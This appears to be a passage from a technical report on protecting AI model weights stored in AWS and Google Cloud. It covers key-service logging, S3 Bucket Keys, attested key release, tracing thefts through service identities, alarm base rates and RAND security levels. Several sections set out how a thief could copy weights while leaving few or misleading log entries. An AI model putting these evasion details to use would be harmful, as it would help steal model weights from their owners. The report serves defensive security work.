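| AWS managed key | The AWS service, though the customer can view the policy | Yes |
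| AWS owned key | The AWS service, and only the service can view the policy | No |

AWS stopped creating AWS managed keys for new services in 2021 and now uses AWS owned keys for default encryption. These are free and need no upkeep, but the owner of the weights can't see logs of their use. Google Cloud's default keys have the same drawback, because customers can't view the keys or their usage logs.

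For weights in S3, a customer managed key is the best of the three. An AWS managed key works only within one account, so a Bedrock import in another account couldn't read the files. Resource control policies, which can limit access to keys across an organisation, also don't apply to AWS managed keys.

### What a KMS entry contains

AWS classes Decrypt as a management event, so CloudTrail records it by default. If data events were off during a theft, the owner may still have up to 90 days of Decrypt entries in Event history.

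Keeping records for longer requires a trail, and an owner trying to save money can leave the KMS entries out of it. Encrypt, Decrypt and GenerateDataKey (the request that creates a data key) typically make up more than 99% of KMS events, according to AWS's *Logging management events*. The owner can exclude all KMS events from the trail, or record only "Write" events, which don't include Decrypt. An intruder with the right permission could also exclude KMS events, although AWS records that change in a PutEventSelectors entry.

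For a Bedrock import of the example model, one Decrypt entry might look roughly like this (the record is an illustration based on AWS's field definitions):

```
eventSource:          kms.amazonaws.com
eventName:            Decrypt
userIdentity.type:    AssumedRole
userIdentity.arn:     assumed-role/WeightsImport/[session name]
keyId:                [the owner's key]
encryptionContext:    aws:s3:arn = example-weights/model-001-of-100
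```

The last field is the encryption context, a set of labels that S3 attaches when it encrypts a file and must supply again to decrypt it. By default, the labels include the object's ARN, so the log entry shows which weight file S3 decrypted. The owner can add a label at upload, such as a project name, but it shouldn't contain anything secret because AWS doesn't encrypt it.

The role appears in the entry because S3 calls KMS through a forward access session, using the role's permissions. Bedrock may not appear, because the invokedBy field holds only one service and S3 called KMS. As in the storage log, the engineer who started the import doesn't appear.

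The encryption context can sometimes identify the resource for which a service was acting. In AWS's sample entry for CloudTrail encrypting one of its own log files, the caller is listed only as "cloudtrail.amazonaws.com", but the context contains the trail's ARN. This would help an owner tell apart several trails that used the same key. It would help less with the CloudFront attack, because S3 sets the context for a stored object. The entry would identify the weight file, which the investigator already suspects was read, but not the stranger's distribution.

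If someone in another account tries to use the owner's key and KMS refuses, the attempt appears only in the other account's log, so the owner won't see it.

### Grants and kms:ViaService

On AWS, anyone reading the weights also needs permission to use the key. The technical blog Barking Iguana says this permission can come from the key's own policy, a policy attached to the caller's identity, or a grant. A grant is a permission that someone can add to a key and later remove without editing the key's policy, which makes it convenient for a service that needs the key for one job. An owner who reviews only the key's policy could miss an identity with a grant, so searching CloudTrail for CreateGrant entries is worthwhile.

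The kms:ViaService policy condition restricts a key to requests that come through a particular AWS service. According to an answer in AWS re:Post's *auditing kms aws owned key*, AWS managed keys use this condition so that only the service can use the key, and only on the customer's behalf. An owner could write a similar rule that lets the WeightsImport role use the key only through S3. Someone who stole the role's credentials then couldn't use the key by calling KMS directly.

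They could still ask S3 for the file, however, and S3's request to KMS would satisfy the rule.

### S3 Bucket Keys and the missing entries

By default, S3 calls KMS for every request to read an encrypted object. The 10,000 requests for the example model would therefore produce 10,000 Decrypt entries, each showing which of the 100 files was requested.

Many customers don't want to pay for so many calls. AWS offers S3 Bucket Keys, which can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%. KMS creates a bucket-level key, which S3 keeps for a limited time and uses to protect the data keys of many objects without calling KMS again.

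AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes a safeguard for the audit trail. S3 fetches the bucket-level key at least once for each requester, so that CloudTrail records the requester's use of it. But the entry contains the bucket's ARN instead of the object's. For the example model, the possibilities are roughly as follows:

| Set-up | Requests to S3 | Decrypt entries | What each entry identifies |
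|---|---|---|---|
| S3's default encryption | 10,000 | None | Nothing |
| Customer managed key, files read in ranges | 10,000 | 10,000 | One weight file |
| Customer managed key, files read whole | 100 | 100 | One weight file |
| The same key with a Bucket Key | 10,000 | At least 1 | The bucket |
| The same, when the role has just read the model | 10,000 | Possibly none | Nothing |

The number in the fourth row depends partly on when the owner uploaded the files. If the owner uploaded all 100 in an hour, one bucket-level key might cover them, and reading the whole terabyte might produce a single log entry. If the upload took several weeks, there would probably be more keys and so more entries. Either way, the investigator can't tell whether the reader took one file or all of them.

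The last row is more worrying. S3 treats callers as different requesters if they use different roles or accounts, or the same role under different limits. But AWS has since let separate sessions of one role share a bucket-level key if their limits match. Suppose Diego starts a legitimate import, and an intruder starts another shortly afterwards with the same role. S3 may reuse the bucket-level key from Diego's import, and the key log would then show no sign of the intruder's.

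Bucket Keys also make it harder for the owner to cut off a thief. Later requests that use the bucket-level key don't go through KMS, so KMS doesn't check them against the key's policy. If the owner notices a download in progress and removes the role's permission to use the key, the download might not stop at once. Changing the bucket's policy as well is safer, because S3 still checks whether the role may read the object.

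The saving matters most to customers with millions of objects. An owner with 100 large weight files can reasonably leave Bucket Keys off for that bucket and have the loading program fetch larger ranges, which also reduces KMS calls. Turning Bucket Keys on later affects only new objects, so an intruder couldn't use the setting to reduce the log entries for existing weights without also copying the files.

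### Google's key log and the reader's name

By contrast, Google Cloud says that when the owner uses their own key, the project's Cloud Storage service agent decrypts the object for anyone allowed to read it. The reader needs no permission on the key.

The owner therefore doesn't get the second check on the reader that AWS provides. The key log is probably less informative too. If it records the agent that used the key, the entries for reads by Diego, Vertex AI or a thief would look much alike, and the owner would need the storage log to tell them apart.

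The key log isn't on by default either. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* lists Decrypt under DATA_READ, the same category that owners have to switch on to log reads of stored objects. An owner who forgot to switch it on for stored objects could easily have forgotten to do so for keys too.

A customer-managed key is still useful on Google Cloud, because disabling it makes every read of the files it encrypts fail. An owner could keep the key for an archived model disabled and enable it only for planned work. While the key is disabled, someone with access to the bucket could list the files but couldn't download them.

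On Azure, an owner who uses their own key can check whether the key's log records every read by reading a few blobs and counting the new entries. If each read produces one entry, the log can support an investigation as KMS logs do when Bucket Keys are off.

### Key Access Justifications

Google also gives some customers a reason for each use of their keys. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, this feature works only with Assured Workloads, Google's service for customers with regulatory requirements. Some of the packages customers can choose record the reasons in the key log, and some let the customer refuse requests based on them.

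Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines the reasons:

| Code | Whose access it covers |
|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | The customer's own accounts, including work that Google's systems do as a result |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Automated Google systems, for example to back up, index or cache data |
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Google, for a support case that the customer opened |
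| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google staff who are debugging or repairing systems |
| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Google staff who are dealing with a suspected outage |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google, for checks on security, fraud, abuse or compliance |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google, in response to a legal demand |
| CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | The customer, automated systems or support, when a fault prevents a more precise code |
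| REASON_NOT_EXPECTED | A service that doesn't fully support the feature |
| REASON_UNSPECIFIED | Unknown, perhaps because of a bug |

The first two codes also have versions that begin with "MODIFIED". Google uses these if, in the past seven days, a Google administrator reset the organisation's most powerful account or an emergency operation by Google touched the same project or folder. An intruder who talked Google's support staff into resetting that account would trigger a modified code, so an owner might want an alarm on these codes.

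Access Transparency, Google's log of access by its staff, leaves out standard automated systems. The reason code GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION partly closes this gap, because it should appear in the key log when such a system decrypts the weights with an enrolled key. An owner could at least count the entries with this code and ask Google about a sudden rise.

But the code for normal work is very broad. Diego's import, a scheduled load by a service agent and a theft with Diego's stolen credentials would all produce CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS. Google's systems also assign the code, so the owner relies on Google to classify its own access correctly.

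### What an owner can refuse

The sample entry in Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* has a key policy that allows the key to be used for only two reasons, the customer's own access and automated system operations. Under this policy, the key service should refuse requests made because of a support case, a staff review or a legal demand. This is a stronger control than a log, which Google writes only after the operation has finished.

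Google warns that refusing either of the two allowed reasons makes the customer's service unavailable. It also recommends allowing the catch-all code for faults, since a refusal could cause an outage. So an owner can refuse most access by Google's staff, but can't refuse automated access without stopping the model.

The exception is a model that nobody is using, because its owner can refuse every request to use the key, or disable the key, and lose nothing until the model is needed again.

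### Keys outside the cloud

The owner can also keep the master key outside the provider's systems, in an external key manager. The provider then has to send that manager a request whenever it needs to decrypt a data key, and the manager can keep a log that nobody at the provider can edit.

AWS calls its version an external key store. KMS sends requests to the owner's key manager through a proxy program. AWS's *Decrypt* shows that the CloudTrail entry includes the external key's identifier and a request ID. AWS suggests using this ID to match a failed request with the proxy's own log, if the proxy keeps one. Matching successful requests this way would be more useful to an owner of weights, because a decryption in the proxy's log with no matching CloudTrail entry would be suspicious.

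Two makers of key managers, Fortanix and Thales, support Key Access Justifications on Google Cloud. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* describes a setting that requires Google to supply an approved reason before the manager will encrypt or decrypt a key. Thales' software enforces the rule, so a fault or an intruder inside Google's key service couldn't switch it off, although the reason still comes from Google.

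External keys don't necessarily make the record more detailed. The external log can include only what the provider sends, and S3 Bucket Keys also work with external keys, so one log entry could again cover a terabyte of data.

External keys also add a risk, because AWS makes the customer responsible for keeping them available and durable. If the customer's key manager fails, machines that need to load the model can't, and if the customer permanently loses the key, the stored weights can't be decrypted.

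### Reads that need no new key request

Any key log can miss reads of the weights, because a program that already has the data key doesn't need to request it again. AWS's *Generate data keys* states that KMS does not store, manage or track data keys after issuing them.

Amazon SQS, a service that passes messages between programs, can go without creating new key-log entries for as long as it reuses a data key. A customer can set that period to anything from one minute to 24 hours, with five minutes as the default, according to an answer on AWS re:Post. The person who asked had expected to find a Decrypt entry soon after SQS encrypted a message, but the person who answered explained that SQS still had the key.

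For model weights, the larger gap in key logs comes after decryption. A machine that serves the model may load the weights once and keep them in memory for weeks. Somebody who copies them from that memory doesn't use the master key, so the key log doesn't record the copying. Google says that Key Access Justifications governs only the step from stored data to data in use.

A key log records when files are decrypted, but not how many copies people make afterwards. It would be useful against an intruder who sets up a new import or replication job, since a new job usually needs a key, but nearly useless against one who has broken into a machine where the model is already running.

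### Releasing keys only to approved software

Attested key release is meant to control what happens to a data key after it leaves the key service. The service checks a machine's attestation and releases the key only if the machine's software is on the owner's approved list.

On AWS, this works with Nitro Enclaves, which are sealed-off virtual machines, and with ordinary EC2 virtual machines that have a security chip called NitroTPM. AWS (2025) announced the latter in September 2025. The process is roughly this:

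1. The owner encrypts the weights before storing them, and prepares a disk image with the approved serving software.
2. AWS produces a measurement of the image, a kind of fingerprint that changes if the contents change.
3. The owner writes a key policy that allows decryption only for a machine with that measurement.
4. A machine starts and sends KMS a signed document that contains its measurement and a public key.
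5. KMS checks the document, then encrypts the data key with that public key.
6. The machine opens the reply with its private key and decrypts the weights.

As AWS explains, only the attested enclave or virtual machine can open the reply, so someone who intercepted it would have nothing usable.

When the owner encrypts the weights before uploading them, S3 holds only files it cannot decrypt. Someone could still use CloudFront, a replication rule or a stolen service token to copy all 100 files, but to read them they would also need to get the data key out of an approved machine. If S3 handled the encryption instead, it would decrypt the files for any reader with the right permissions, without the check on the machine.

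But ordinary cloud services couldn't read the weights either. An import into Bedrock would presumably fail unless Bedrock supported the owner's encryption, so the method suits an owner who runs the model on their own virtual machines.

Attestation also improves the log. AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* describes an extra field, recipient, that contains details from the attestation document. An investigator could use it to check that approved software received the key. The field concerns the machine and its software, so it wouldn't show which engineer started the machine. To find that out, the investigator would also need the log entry for the request to start it.

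Google Cloud customers can combine external keys with a similar check. For requests from Confidential VMs (Google's virtual machines with encrypted memory), Thales' key manager can accept only those from particular projects, zones and machines.

Attested release only partly closes the gap. The approved software has to hold the whole model unencrypted, so a flaw in it could still leak the model. Anyone who can edit the key policy can approve different software, so changes to that policy are as sensitive as the weights. The owner also has to trust the hardware and systems that produce the measurements, which on AWS belong to the provider.

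It is unclear whether any developer protects a leading model this way in production. *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who's Checking the Enclave?*, a post by the cloud-security company Prowler, recommends keeping a language model's weights encrypted and letting only an attested enclave decrypt them, but it describes a design, not a particular company's deployment. Bedrock comes closer, since AWS says the services in Mantle that handle model weights use attestation. But a machine can attest to its software without the decryption of the weights depending on the result. A developer whose model runs on Bedrock would need to ask AWS whether the key is withheld from a machine that fails the check, and who can change that rule.

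## Could an owner detect and trace a theft made through a service identity?

Suppose the owner of the example model hears in June that somebody outside the company is running a copy. The model's 100 files are in an S3 bucket in the owner's account, and every data-access log is on. The owner's machines load the model a thousand times a day. An investigator has to find one extra full read among about 10 million log entries a day, and then work out who caused it.

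The investigator starts with the storage log and groups the reads by role and temporary key. They keep the groups that cover all 100 files, then set aside those that match the startup of one of the owner's machines. Which groups remain, if any, depends on how the thief used the service.

### An intruder with an employee's credentials

Say the intruder stole Diego's credentials, which can't read the weights but can set up jobs. At two in the morning they start a job in which an AWS service assumes a role, reads the bucket and copies the files to a bucket in another account. The investigator could piece this together as follows:

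1. The storage log has 10,000 reads under the role's name, probably with the name of the service.
2. The temporary key in those entries, if AWS included it, matches an AssumeRole entry from a few minutes earlier. This confirms that the service assumed the role.
3. Shortly before that, the configuration log has the request that created the job, with Diego's name, the role and the destination bucket.
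4. The same entry contains the network address that sent the request. If Diego has never used that address, he may not have sent it.
5. A search for the address turns up whatever else the intruder did with his credentials.

The owner can now answer all four questions, but the answer to the fourth points to an innocent employee. The link between the reads and the job is also weaker if several people started jobs that night. With its own logs, the owner can trace the theft only as far as a network address and a bucket in a stranger's account.

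Network flow logs, which record the addresses that exchanged data and how much they sent, would probably add nothing, because the files travel between two buckets over AWS's own network and never cross the owner's. If the intruder instead had the service load the model onto one of the owner's virtual machines and then uploaded it from there, any flow log the owner kept would show about a terabyte leaving for an outside address, but it wouldn't list the files.

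### Another customer who steers the service

Now suppose the thief is a stranger who pointed a CloudFront distribution at the bucket, whose policy lets CloudFront read it unconditionally. The storage log has 10,000 reads by CloudFront, with no role or temporary key to trace. There's no job to find either, because the stranger set up the distribution in their own account.

If the owner has never used CloudFront for this bucket, a single read by CloudFront is enough to raise suspicion. If the owner does use it, the investigator has to look for CloudFront fetches with no matching request in the logs of the owner's own distribution. The configuration log can show who wrote the loose bucket policy that made the theft possible, but that person is probably an administrator who made a mistake months ago, not the thief.

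On AWS, the log records the read and the service that made it. It identifies the stranger's account only if CloudTrail filled in the newer inScopeOf field, and it contains no information about the initiator. A similar theft on Google Cloud would leave the stranger's project number in each log entry if the service used a separate agent for each project.

### Somebody with the provider's credentials

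Attackers have obtained a cloud provider's credentials before. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook email, in which the attackers obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge authentication tokens, and entered the email accounts of dozens of organisations. A thief could try something similar to reach model weights.

If the thief used Bedrock's identity to assume the owner's import role, the log would contain an AssumeRole entry by Bedrock, followed by 10,000 reads. Both would look normal. The evidence of theft would be the absence of a request to create an import job. Before relying on that, an investigator would have to rule out a delayed job, an automatic retry and a gap in the log.

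CloudTrail would show the service's name instead of the thief's network address, and there may be no customer or initiator to trace. If the thief read the files below the customer interface, the storage log would have no entries for the theft, and the only trace might be in the encryption-key log.

### With default settings, or in the provider's account

The results are much worse if the owner never turned on the data-access logs, or if the weights are in an account like the ones Bedrock runs for model developers:

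| Who used the service | All logs on, owner's account | Default settings, owner's account | Provider-run account |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder with an employee's credentials | The reads, service, role, job, destination and employee's name | The job, role and employee's name, but no reads | Employees can't configure this account, so the intruder needs another way in |
| Another customer | The reads and service, and sometimes the customer's account | Only the loose bucket policy | Nothing |
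| Somebody with the provider's credentials | The reads and service, if they used the normal interface | At most, a role assumption with no matching job | Nothing |

Default settings still leave a record of the intruder's job. A log entry showing that someone set up a copy to an outside account is strong evidence that they tried to take the weights, even if nothing proves that the service read every file. A provider-run account blocks the intruder's simplest method, but the developer has to rely on the provider to notice anything else.

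### Why service reads are hard to flag

Noticing a theft without a tip is harder than investigating a known one, because the theft looks so much like the owner's normal loads. It adds 10,000 reads to a day that already has 10 million, an increase of 0.1%.

Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, publishes a detection rule that could in principle help. *AWS Exfiltration via Anomalous GetObject API Activity* counts each identity's S3 reads in ten-minute windows and flags unusual counts. This could work well for an employee who normally reads a few files a day. But a service identity that makes a thousand loads a day averages about seven per window, and if the loads start at random times, that number typically varies by two or three. A theft under the same identity would turn a window of seven loads into one of eight, which is nearly as common.

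The rule also comes with an empty filter where customers can add their own exemptions. An owner who gets too many alarms about the role that loads the model will be tempted to exempt that role.

Some detection rules exempt cloud services. Elastic's rule for stolen credential files does this to avoid alarms about S3 replication, restores from Glacier (AWS's archive storage) and other internal copying. Elastic wrote the rule on 27 May 2026 and updated it on 18 September, according to detection.fyi, so the exemption is recent.

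Elastic's rule exempts only log entries with the identity type AWSService. That is sensible for a rule that has to run at thousands of companies, but it could miss replication, which is one of the easiest ways to steal a whole bucket. AWS describes replication as work that a service does through a role, so some of these reads may have the type AssumedRole and still trigger the rule. An owner can check by replicating a dummy file and looking at the identity type in the log entry. Elastic's rule is only one example, so it doesn't show how many companies exempt cloud services from their own alarms.

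### Signals that are easier to use

An owner can write a more specific rule for its own bucket than a general one, because probably only a few services should ever read the weights. An alarm for reads by any other service would catch the CloudFront theft at the first file. It would also catch an intruder who used a new kind of job, but not one who used the normal import role, and it would miss most misuse of a provider's credentials.

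If the log includes the source account, project or directory for which a service acted, the owner can also compare it with a list of its own. On AWS, this again depends on whether CloudTrail filled in the field.

A destination outside the organisation may be the best signal of theft, because the owner can look for it in the configuration log before or during the copying. Replication rules should rarely point to an account outside the organisation, so somebody can check each case by hand. On Google Cloud, the log entry for the read can also include the destination bucket. This signal doesn't help with services, such as CloudFront, that deliver the files directly to the thief.

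Another signal is a full read with no matching deployment. To find one, the owner compares each complete set of reads with a record of machine starts, approved copies and import jobs. Of these signals, only this one would be likely to catch somebody who used the right service, role and account. It requires good records, though. A machine that crashes halfway through and starts again could look like a theft, and a thief who took ten files a day for ten days might never produce a full read on any one day.

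RAND suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open, and raising an alarm if anybody opens it. The idea suits service identities, since a thief who tells a service to copy everything will also copy the decoy. Backup services and malware scanners will open it too, so the owner would need to put it where they don't run. RAND notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

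### A base-rate calculation

Even an accurate alarm will mostly be wrong if thefts are rare enough. Suppose that the owner's machines load the model 365,000 times a year and that one theft happens every ten years. An alarm on unusual loads catches 90% of thefts and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate loads. (All the numbers here are hypothetical.)

Let t be the number of thefts a year, d the share that the alarm catches, n the number of legitimate loads and f the share that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is then:

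t × d / (t × d + n × f) = 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 365,000 × 0.001) = 0.09 / 365.09

This is about 0.025%, or one alarm in 4,000. The owner would get a false alarm every day, and after a few months whoever handles the alarms would probably stop looking closely.

Suppose the owner also checks each alarm against the record of machine starts, and investigates only those with no matching start. If 95% of thefts have no matching start, but only one in 200 false alarms do, the false alarms fall from 365 a year to about 1.8, and the real ones from 0.09 to 0.0855. Only about 4.5% of the remaining alarms are real, but with fewer than two a year, an investigator can spend several days on each.

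The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent, but an outage could make hundreds of machines restart at once and also damage the record of their starts. The owner would then get a burst of alarms on the same day, and a patient thief could wait for such a day.

Splunk's rule *AWS S3 Exfiltration Behavior Identified* combines signals in this way. It raises an alarm only when at least two separate detections point to the same thing and cover at least two kinds of attacker behaviour, such as collecting files and moving them out. A theft that triggers only one detection therefore goes unnoticed. To avoid this, an owner should let the strongest signals, such as a copy to an unknown account, raise an alarm on their own.

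### How quickly the entries arrive

CloudTrail typically delivers logs within about five minutes of a request, but AWS doesn't guarantee this, according to its *Working with CloudTrail log files*. Tracebit, a security company, measured the delay and found AWS's figure accurate. Alerts arrive later than the logs. A customer of Panther, which sells security monitoring, reported about 15 minutes between an event and the alert, and Panther replied in 2024 that this was within reasonable limits.

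A service that copies 1.1 gigabytes a second would finish copying the example model in 15 minutes, just as the owner's staff received the alert. At a tenth of that speed, the copy would take two and a half hours, which leaves time to remove the role's permissions if someone is available to respond. An alarm on the job's creation gains a little time, but it depends on the same log.

Logs alone are thus a poor way to stop a fast theft, though the delay hardly matters for tracing one afterwards.

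### Keeping the logs, and proving that they are complete

An owner may discover the theft long after it happened. If the intruder struck in January and the investigation starts in June, the entry with Diego's name is no longer in CloudTrail's free 90-day history. An owner should keep log entries for as long as the model is worth stealing. The entries for jobs and role assumptions matter as much as those for reads and take up much less of the log, so an owner who can't afford to keep everything should delete the read entries first.

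An intruder may try to destroy the evidence. When CloudTrail's integrity validation is turned on, AWS computes a hash of each log file and signs the result. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. AWS says this makes it computationally infeasible to change, delete or forge a log file without detection.

The fingerprints go into hourly digest files, each of which refers to the one before it. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, so an investigator can tell a period without activity from one whose logs were deleted. An intruder who turns validation off and on again also leaves a visible break in the chain, because the first new digest refers to no earlier file.

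Validation can reveal a deletion but can't restore the deleted entries. The logs should therefore go to a separate account, where the people and roles that handle the weights can't delete anything. An intruder could still interrupt delivery, for example by making the log bucket unreachable. CloudTrail then retries delivery for 30 days, so the owner can recover the entries if somebody notices in that time.

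None of this protects against AWS itself or someone who has taken over its logging system. A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since CloudTrail wrote it, but not that CloudTrail recorded everything that happened.

### What only the provider can find out

In each of the three investigations, the owner eventually has to ask the provider for help. For the intruder's job, the owner needs to know who controls the destination account and whether the files have already left it. AWS can check the account's registration and payment details, though it may require a legal order before sharing another customer's information. Those details might be false or belong to another victim.

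For the CloudFront theft, AWS may be the only party that can identify the stranger's distribution. It evidently had this kind of record in the AppSync case. An owner can make the search easier by sending AWS the request IDs from the storage log instead of a general description.

Misuse of the provider's own credentials is the hardest case, because the provider must investigate its own staff and systems. It would have to establish which machine used the service's identity, which internal job was running there and who started it. AWS says it can trace every operator action to a real person, but an owner who asks whether somebody misused Bedrock's identity would largely have to trust the answer. A contract could help by requiring the provider to keep records of this activity for a set time and let an outside investigator see them.

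### What weight-security guidance asks for

RAND based its 2024 report partly on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level adds to the one below. These are the main requirements for logs and cloud storage:

| Level | Logs | Where the weights are |
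|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Which account accessed the weights, and when | Mainly with standard cloud providers |
| SL2 | All sensitive interactions, in a store that accepts new entries but no edits | On servers only, with checks for unapproved copies |
| SL3 | Automated alarms, and people who review samples | On a cloud network for sensitive data, using machines that no other organisation shares |
| SL4 | Hardware that prevents edits, and an alarm for any communication outside a small set of known uses | On physically separate machines |
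| SL5 | As in SL4 | On a completely isolated network, or inside special tamper-proof devices |

The SL1 log would be enough to trace an employee who opened the files personally. For a service identity, the log could list just a role or a service's name as the account, so an owner could meet the requirement and still not know who started the read. The SL4 alarm is much stricter, but a thief who copied the model through the normal import role might stay within the known uses.

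SL3 also bars third-party services from having access to the weights. RAND allows cloud storage at that level, so it evidently doesn't count the storage provider as a forbidden third party. It's less clear whether RAND would count an import into Bedrock as forbidden access. A strict reading would rule out most of the services that this kind of theft depends on. RAND suspects that SL4's requirements for separate machines aren't feasible with standard cloud service, though a provider might offer something more specialised.

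In addition to logs, RAND wants hardware at SL4 to limit how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. It suggests a yearly total of about 5% of the weights' size. For the example one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so copying all the weights would take 20 years.

RAND warns that a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models can work fairly well with 4 bits per parameter, which would halve the size to 500 gigabytes. If a quarter of the weights were enough to be dangerous, the thief would need only 125 gigabytes, which would take two and a half years to extract. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. Its experts disagreed about these limits, and some thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

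The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", with no connection to outside networks and a physical limit on outgoing data. The limit is meant to hold even if nobody detects an attempted theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. A cloud service outside the enclave couldn't read the weights, so there would be no reads by that service to trace, but the owner would lose the convenience of using it.

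The draft has no separate section on audit logs, but Thiergart and colleagues list only what SL5 adds to a US government catalogue of security controls, and say that most controls from existing high-security standards still apply. They do ask for tamper-evident logs of the checks on what software the AI chips are running. The listed contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among them a deputy security chief at Anthropic, but the draft states that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

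The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort toward the same level. Nevo led the work on RAND's 2024 report, which said that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* are less demanding. They direct auditors to check for cloud-specific policies, such as audit logging in the systems that build and run models. That is a reasonable start, but a company could pass this check with a log that records every read but names only the service. An auditor could learn more by picking one read by a service identity and asking the company to identify who started it.

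Developers' public assurances can leave the same gap. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an older statement in which OpenAI called Microsoft its technology partner. OpenAI also said that, to keep the weights under control, it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model. API access keeps the files away from ordinary customers, but the statement doesn't address how OpenAI would trace a read by one of Microsoft's own services.
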